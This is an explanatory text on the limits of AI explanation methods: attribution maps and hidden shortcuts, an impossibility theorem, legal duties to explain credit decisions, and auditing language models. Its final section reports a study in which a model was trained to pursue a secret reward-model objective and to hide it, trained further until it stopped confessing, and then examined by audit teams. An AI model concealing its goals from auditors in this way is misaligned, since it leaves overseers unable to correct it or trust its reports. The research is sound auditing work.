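Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. In some training sets, they gave every image of one class a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, which the network could use as a shortcut. They then added the shortcut to images of other classes and measured how often the network switched its prediction to the class paired with the shortcut. They classified a network as a shortcut model if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three shortcuts.

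They compared maps with a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
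| Shortcut model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An engineer who already suspects the tag can see it highlighted in the map of a tagged image. But the tag is highlighted nearly as much for a network that doesn't use it, so she might reject a sound model. For the blurred background, the scores in the first row drop to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps don't reveal the shortcut even when she knows about it.

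The last row covers the engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut and looks only at ordinary images. High similarity would mean that the shortcut model's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut. For three of the four methods the similarity is weak, so the maps differ, but the engineer has only one of the two networks and can't make the comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply, proposes a different way to measure how far explanations of shortcut and normal models diverge, and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

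The study also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw scores for how strongly a class depended on named concepts, and others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives median ratings.

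| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: shortcut model | Warned: normal model | Warned: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. The concept scores could help them because somebody had already thought to include the shortcut among the concepts. Among the other explanations, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating for the shortcut model from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would probably not withdraw a classifier over neutral ratings.

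This result is much worse than in the husky experiment, where nearly all the students noticed the snow. But those students saw photographs that contained the shortcut, and the researchers asked them how the classifier told the animals apart.

Later work supports the warning about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on pictures of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on data where the watermark predicted the label, some where it appeared equally often in both classes, and some where it never appeared. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every case. Two baselines that used no network also highlighted it, which suggests that the maps largely reflected how conspicuous the watermark was.

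The evidence on clean images is more mixed. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on pictures with a white marker in the top-left corner of every car. On test images without the marker, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. An engineer who saw Grad-CAM highlight an empty corner in many pictures might well become suspicious. But the marker was always in the same place, and the textbook warns that such tools work "only if you know to check". *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) ran a similar experiment with a planted patch and found that Grad-CAM could not show the patch on a misclassified image that did not contain it. The paper instead traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images, where the patch is present.

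### What the impossibility theorem proves

A better attribution method might still reveal the shortcuts that the methods in these experiments missed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for a family of methods defined by two properties, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Let φⱼ be the attribution of feature j for a model f at the input x, and let X be drawn from a baseline, such as the training data or a black image.

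- Complete: φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]
- Linear: if f is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then φⱼ is the attribution that fⱼ would get on its own.

Now suppose someone wants to decide between two hypotheses about how f behaves when feature j changes a little, for example whether a brighter pixel raises the score or lowers it. They may use any rule they like, but the rule sees only the attributions. Its specificity, Spec, is the lowest probability of a right answer over all models for which the first hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity, Sens, is the same for the second hypothesis. If the model class is rich enough, then

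Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, since it gives 0.5 for both. A class is "rich enough", roughly, if it contains models that behave either way near x and vary freely elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The baseline must also include values outside the range of small changes in question.

One pixel is enough to show why. Its brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black, 0. Here are the outputs of three possible models, with straight lines between the points:

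| Model | f(0) | f(0.4) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flat | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Falling | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to be f(0.5) − f(0) = 0.4 for all three models. If a rule outputs "falling" with probability p when the attribution is 0.4, it is correct for the falling model with probability p and for the rising model with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the rising model had f(0) = 0.6 instead, its attribution would be zero even though the pixel affects the score. In a model that adds up separate functions of many pixels, linearity means that each pixel has the same problem.

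The earlier AND and OR lenders also shared an explanation, but that could have been an isolated case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour someone wants to test, some models differ in exactly that behaviour but get the same attribution.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output depended much on that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

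The image result is so negative partly because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature. A hospital tag covers hundreds of pixels, so nobody needs to know the effect of just one. The theorem also leaves gradients reliable for small enough changes to the input, because a gradient measures the effect of such changes.

### Asking the network directly

The same paper gives a method that does work, which is to change the feature and see what happens. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the question is whether it moves by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ. With n random queries, a simple test achieves

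Spec = 1 and Sens = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels need roughly 20,000 queries. At the same rate of growth, the 25 pixels of a five-by-five marker would need about 20 billion.

An investigator who suspects a particular mark can avoid nearly all of these problems by pasting the mark onto some images and counting how many predictions change. The 2022 study used this test to establish which of its networks relied on shortcuts before any saliency maps were computed. Direct testing gives a better answer than attribution whenever the investigator knows what to test for. Attribution is still useful for suggesting shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for, as in the case of the engineer who hasn't been told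 about the hospital tag.

### Disagreement between methods

An engineer who runs several explanation methods may get conflicting explanations. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study for the same paper, participants either used an arbitrary rule to resolve the conflict, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

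*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about their behavior. This restricts the choice of model, since the explanations now influence training. Agreement also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because two methods can make the same mistake.

Faithfulness scores do not settle the matter either. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One is to check whether the attributions add up to the change in output, a test that any complete method passes automatically. *DeepFaith* (2025) averaged ranks over ten faithfulness metrics for a network that classifies medical scans. Kernel SHAP came near the top at 4.2, and the plain gradient near the bottom at 13.2. Yet the gradient passes the weight-randomisation test, and SHAP is subject to the impossibility theorem.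 Neither ranking is wrong, because the tests measure different properties.

Some measures reward maps that misrepresent what the classifier relies on. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares 15 methods on three image datasets using nine metrics. One metric, the "pointing game", checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map would fail this test because its highest-scoring pixel would be in the snow.

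*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof relies on the Rashomon effect, in which equally good models use different features. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so this limit matters for images as well as for credit files.

Attributions can also mislead because somebody wants them to, as several studies cited by Adebayo and colleagues have demonstrated.

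### Better ways to search

Post-hoc explanation has found faults that nobody planted as a test. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a technique called SpRAy, which computes attribution maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. An unusual group may contain images that the network handles in an unusual way. SpRAy revealed that a classifier was recognising horses partly by photographers' watermarks. A person still has to look at each group and decide whether it reflects a fault.

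Analysing maps across a whole dataset addresses a weakness of the earlier experiments, in which people judged a few maps one at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often appear rarely or in different places in different images, and it summarises maps by named parts of the picture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) ranks image regions by importance across a dataset. It compares the network under test with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute. This gives the engineer the comparison she lacked, if she can guess which attribute to worry about and has the data to train the other two networks.

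*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that SpRAy did not reliably identify shortcuts, especially when the irrelevant feature often appears with the object. The paper's own method generates altered images and measures how the predictions change. It revealed large differences between two networks of similar accuracy, one of which relied more on broad, low-level cues.

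Other recent methods also change the input and observe the result, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that read a chest X-ray together with text. Normally the text accounted for 71.7% of the attribution, but when the researchers planted a hospital mark on the X-ray, the image accounted for 77.7%. The method also located the mark far more accurately than the alternatives. The test used only ten X-ray cases per group before filtering.

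*Hide and Seek* (2026) trained a series of networks to rely increasingly on a planted shortcut. Its method's attributions to the real content of the images fell as they should, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. On one of these datasets, a rival method that fits a layer of named concepts to a finished network had a correlation of −0.84, giving the real concepts the most weight when the network had stopped using them.

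Automated searches can help find shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. *UNBOX* (2026) generates images and descriptions that a classifier responds to strongly, without access to its training data or activations. For "baseball player", it produced general outdoor-sports scenery more than anything specific to baseball. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) built 130 image models with 18 known kinds of misplaced reliance to measure how often an automated investigator finds them. This is a fairer test than planting a tag that the experimenters already know how to look for, but it still covers only faults that somebody thought to build in.

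### Verifying outputs instead

In their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think explaining such models to their users is misguided. They focus on post-hoc explanations meant to win the trust of users such as doctors and patients, and argue that any explanation simple enough for these readers to follow leaves out too much detail to be faithful.

In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased model gave predictions with explanations. The explanations failed as a safeguard because they did not help the clinicians notice the bias. The drop in accuracy combines the effects of the biased predictions and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations themselves reduced accuracy.

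Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts verify a model's outputs instead. Panels of specialists would set standards for their own field, test predictions under controlled conditions, certify the systems that pass and keep auditing them. Everyone else would rely on the experts, as patients rely on a pharmacist. Clinical trials showed that paracetamol works, so doctors have safely used it for decades without fully understanding its mechanism.

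Afroogh and colleagues still want developers to use attribution and studies of a network's internals for debugging, as long as nobody presents the results to users as reasons. Most of the successes in this section, such as finding the watermarks on the horse pictures, are examples of such debugging. They also acknowledge that certification could create bottlenecks, introduce a profession's biases, or come under the control of powerful interests.

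A harder problem is that verification can miss a shortcut for the same reason ordinary testing does. If the test X-rays come from the hospitals that supplied the training data, a network that reads the hospital tag will pass. Drug trials have a similar weakness when their patients differ from those who later take the drug. The panel would need X-rays without the tag, so it would first have to suspect that the network was relying on the tag. Afroogh and colleagues do not explain what would lead the panel to suspect this, except the developers' own analysis.

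Checking individual outputs is no easier. A radiologist can confirm a fracture the network has marked, but if she has to examine every X-ray as carefully as before, the network saves her little work. No expert can verify a prediction about the future, such as whether a patient will survive or a borrower will repay, by the time the decision has to be made.

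## A refused phone contract: what the law asks of an explanation

When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody can check the prediction, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. In the European Union and the United States, though, the applicant can demand an explanation. The main European authority on what that explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

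### The credit check

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". A federal court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing more. CK then took the city to court.

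This time a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to give CK a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

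The intervals suggest that the agency used something like a points table, which people can read. If so, CK couldn't understand the decision because the model was kept secret, as with COMPAS, and a post-hoc method would have added little. The judgment gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show what the agency gained from its choice of model.

The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score disclosed to CK showed very good credit, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

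### What the Court required

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Under Article 22, they can contest such a decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Legal scholars disagreed about whether these articles together create a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble.

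The Vienna court asked what makes information "meaningful", and whether CK had to receive enough of it to check its accuracy. The Court of Justice first compared translations of the word. The Dutch word stresses usefulness, the Romanian one relevance and the Spanish one importance, while the English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that all these meanings apply. It then considered the purpose of the information, and reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

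The court concluded that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this duty. The company must explain the model even if it is complex. In CK's case, the agency also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the result it had attributed to equal weighting.

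The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a description of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, but it did not name an explanation method.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules this out, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Court does not settle the dispute itself, so the Vienna court had to decide what CK would receive.

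### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion closely matches what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Usually they look for the smallest such change. For a lender that requires an estimate of at least 85%, this is

x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.85

where x is the real application, x′ is an altered one and d measures how different they are.

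The applicant from the earlier logistic regression got an estimate of 57%. We assume that their debt ratio of 0.6 means they repay €1,800 a month out of an income of €3,000. An estimate of 85% requires a score s of 1.735, and the applicant has 0.3. Each change in the table is just enough to win approval, except removing all three late payments, which raises the estimate to 92%.

| Change | From | To | Distance d |
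|---|---|---|---|
| Lower repayments | €1,800 | €365 | 2.4 |
| Higher income | €3,000 | €14,800 | 2.4 |
| Older accounts | 2 years | 16.4 years | 2.9 |
| No late payments | 3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fewer late payments and lower repayments | 3 and €1,800 | 1 and €1,765 | 1.4 |

To compare euros with years, the distance measure divides each change by a typical difference between applicants. The typical differences here, all invented, are 0.2 in the debt ratio, 1.5 late payments and 5 years. By this measure, the combined change in the last row is the smallest. If late payments typically differed by only 0.5, the smallest change would be to the debt ratio alone, through either repayments or income.

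The choice of distance therefore affects which explanation the applicant gets. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) lists this dependence as a weakness of counterfactual methods, along with their assumptions about which features can change independently. An applicant who takes out a new loan to pay off old debts, for example, also lowers the average age of their accounts. Nobody can undo a late payment, so the last row helps explain the refusal but is poor advice. A lender that wants to give advice should search only among changes the applicant could make.

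The method works on any model class because it only needs the model's output for altered applications. With a neural network, the lender can't solve for the threshold as it can with logistic regression, but it can submit the same application with lower repayments and check the new estimate. If lower repayments always raise the estimate, the lender can halve the range at each step and find the threshold to the nearest euro in 11 queries. If lower repayments sometimes reduce the estimate, it can try all 1,800 amounts.

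With 20 features there are too many combinations to try, so the search may miss a smaller change. One query still confirms that a reported change would have been enough, but for a neural network it may be impossible to show that no smaller change would have been enough.

If the agency had given CK only the counterfactual that a higher income would have changed the result, she would not have learned whether it had also used her address or sex. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation that lets her understand which of her data the agency used and how, so one counterfactual would probably not be enough.

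### Refusal letters in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons.

With the logistic regression, the lender could rank the features by how far each one lowers the applicant's score compared with an average applicant's. If the average applicant has a debt ratio of 0.3, one late payment and accounts that are eight years old, debt lowers the score by 0.9, late payments by 1.4 and account age by 0.6, so the letter would put late payments first. If the lender instead compared the refused applicant with successful ones, whose average debt ratio might be 0.1, debt would lower the score by 1.5 and come first. So the principal reason can depend on the comparison group, even when a clerk can check the model. With a neural network,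 the lender could use SHAP to produce a similar ranking.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, addressed complex models in two circulars. Announcing the first, the CFPB (2022) said that lenders must give "specific and accurate explanations" whatever model they use. *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that this applied even if the lender could not identify the reasons from its own model. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick a reason on its sample form if that reason did not accurately describe why they had refused someone.

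The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, together with one on algorithmic scores in hiring. They were among 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew at the same time. In a notice quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said that it should not rely on the documents during its review.

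The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. But the regulator's official guidance that an opaque model is no excuse for failing to give them is no longer in effect. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), Venable, another law firm, expects state and federal enforcement and private lawsuits to keep shaping what firms have to do, and notes that courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents.

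### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second European right, whose current wording appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

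Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require a decision to be fully automated. A loan officer who refuses a loan after reading a score might have to explain the refusal. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, infers that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does.

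BEUC also argues that the Court's definition of an explanation should apply to Article 86, since both laws use the word "meaningful". It wants official guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without being asked. BEUC is reading the law as an advocate, and a company could reply that "the main elements" of a decision cover less than the procedure and principles behind it.

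It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit scoring. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

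The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* confirms that the rule classifying these systems as high-risk, Article 6(2), is among the postponed provisions. A lender could therefore argue that its credit model is not legally high-risk until December 2027. For now, an applicant refused by a fully automated system has a safer claim under the GDPR.

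Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender that installs a model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### A free choice of model, on one condition

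These laws require a lender to explain a decision it has already made, but none requires it to use a particular model class. India's duty to give reasons for administrative decisions is similar in that it applies "whatever assisted" the decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Article 13 of the AI Act, one of the postponed duties, comes closer to a rule about design. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, but does not specify how developers should achieve this.

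However, if a model's complexity does not excuse a poor explanation, a lender that cannot adequately explain its network's refusals cannot lawfully use the network to refuse people. The legal argument for a free choice of model therefore depends on post-hoc explanations being good enough, which Ribeiro and colleagues largely assumed.

### Can an approximation state the reasons actually applied?

The best legal argument for allowing a simplified explanation is that the Court ruled out a description of every step and cited official guidelines under which companies should give a simple account of the rationale or criteria. Any such account leaves out most of what a neural network computes, so a company could reasonably conclude that the law accepts simplification.

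But an explanation can be incomplete without being false, and the Court's words "actually applied" seem to exclude false ones. CK's equal-weighting score came with a simple account of how the agency had reached it, but the score did not match the assessment behind the refusal. A surrogate can fail in the same way if it would have approved an applicant whom the network refused. Even when the two agree, a letter based on the surrogate might give income as the reason when the network's decision depended on postcode, which would probably breach the American duty too.

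Attribution scores are harder to judge. LIME and SHAP query the lender's real model, but the lender chooses the baseline and other settings, and it has an interest in how the refusal looks. This conflict of interest worried Bordt and Raidl. Even accurate scores may not help an applicant contest the decision, as with the AND and OR lenders.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* uses credit scoring to argue for "justifiable" AI instead of explainable AI. A lender could justify a refusal, in the ordinary sense of the word, by showing that it was right under proper lending standards, without describing what the network computed. That might protect applicants from bad decisions, but it might not satisfy a duty to state the reasons actually applied, because a lender can find a good reason for a refusal that played no part in the model's output.

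A post-hoc explanation seems most likely to meet the European duty if it lists the data the model used, describes the main criteria, and adds counterfactuals that the lender has checked on the model itself. The description of the criteria is the weak part because, for a neural network, it usually relies on a surrogate model or attribution scores.

Applicants can rarely check any of this themselves. The Court did not require an explanation detailed enough for CK to verify, and it left the data protection authority or court to decide whether to disclose other people's scores. Under the GDPR, these authorities can obtain all the information they need for their work. If that included access to the model, an official could confirm a counterfactual with one query and test for reliance on postcode by changing only the postcode. With a points table, the official could add up CK's points, and so could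 CK if the authority or court let her see the table.

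## Auditing Claude and a model with a planted objective

The auditor of a large language model often doesn't know which part of the input to change, unlike an official who suspects a lender's model of using postcode. The model accepts any text, and a fault may appear in only one kind of conversation among thousands. Developers choose the architecture of these models for capability, and no model designed to be read directly has matched the strongest of them. Anyone who wants to explain a model's behavior therefore has to investigate it after training.

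Such investigations are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of an ordinary model's faults to compare the findings with. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a model a known fault by training it to pursue a secret objective. They then asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it.

### Planting the objective

Marks and colleagues wanted a chatbot whose general objective was to get high scores from reward models, and which hid this objective from its users. A reward model is a separate network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human judges. If it overrates long answers, for instance, the chatbot may learn to ramble.

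*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which later reused the model, describes how it was trained. Marks and colleagues further trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

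By holding some preferences back, researchers could check whether a model had learned the aim or only a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. Their version also acted more often on five preferences that it had only read about. At first it confessed readily when an automated questioner pressed it. They then trained it on pairs of conversations, one with a confession and one without, to favour the one without. Confessions fell to almost zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

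### Four teams and a secret

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that four teams investigated the original model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. In an interview, Marks described human teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

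One successful method needed no knowledge of the model's internals. The model had learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant but not when writing as the user, so it sometimes revealed the objective when an investigator made it write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this method revealed something about the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and that asking the model to continue a third-person passage about the assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on their replication, so developers can apparently prevent these disclosures by training more thoroughly against them.

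The teams also searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading activations. Because the winning teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Later experiments with the same model suggested that the data had mattered a great deal.

### Sparse autoencoders

One proposed reason why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum

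x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction dⱼ is a "feature". It stays the same for every input, while the weight zⱼ measures how strongly the feature is active on the current one. Researchers train the SAE on a large collection of activations to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and λ sets its strength. Some versions drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active at once.

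Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4). The SAE could reproduce it exactly using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with weights 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. It could also reproduce it exactly using the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with a weight of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. This is correct if the network uses that direction for one concept. But if the network stores two concepts along the two axes, and they always appear together in these proportions, the merged feature still has the lower loss.

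The features come without names, so a researcher or another language model has to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. In the replicated model, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active when the model inserted needless decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote, all of which the invented Oxford paper had listed. It was also active on the invented documents. In the original Llama model, though, the same feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an audit with human teams, so they could not say whether anyone would have worked out the objective from this feature.

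### How much of an SAE is learned?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. The researchers generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as concepts do in real text. Four kinds of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance in these activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones, which is discouraging for an auditor looking for an unusual motive.

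On real language models nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. The idea resembles the earlier test of saliency maps on networks with random weights. In one version, they gave every feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly. This version nearly matched a fully trained SAE on the usual measures:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
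|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

For the last measure, the researchers might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

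The features could move more than "slightly" suggests, however. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given target, but a feature within this limit can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the target, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. The comparison shows that high scores on these measures are poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs as such. Some developers go further and doubt that ordinary training leaves clean concepts in a network to be recovered.

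### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in words. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
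2. A "verbalizer" receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe the activation. The researchers put h into the prompt where one token's embedding would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a few short passages z.
3. A "reconstructor" reads only these passages and outputs its own estimate of the activation, AR(z).
4. Training adjusts both models to bring the estimate closer to the original.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two activations:

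L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

To make the result easier to judge, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Untrained copies did not work because the verbalizer, which had never received an activation in place of a word, produced nonsense. So the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and write what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This training brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.

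Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer's reward increases as the reconstruction gets closer to h, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. At 0.71, the squared error is still 29% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. An auditor can't tell whether the missing part contains what she is looking for.

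The loss doesn't reward text for being readable or true. In some early runs without the prepared summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The two models could also have developed a private code hidden in normal-looking sentences. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

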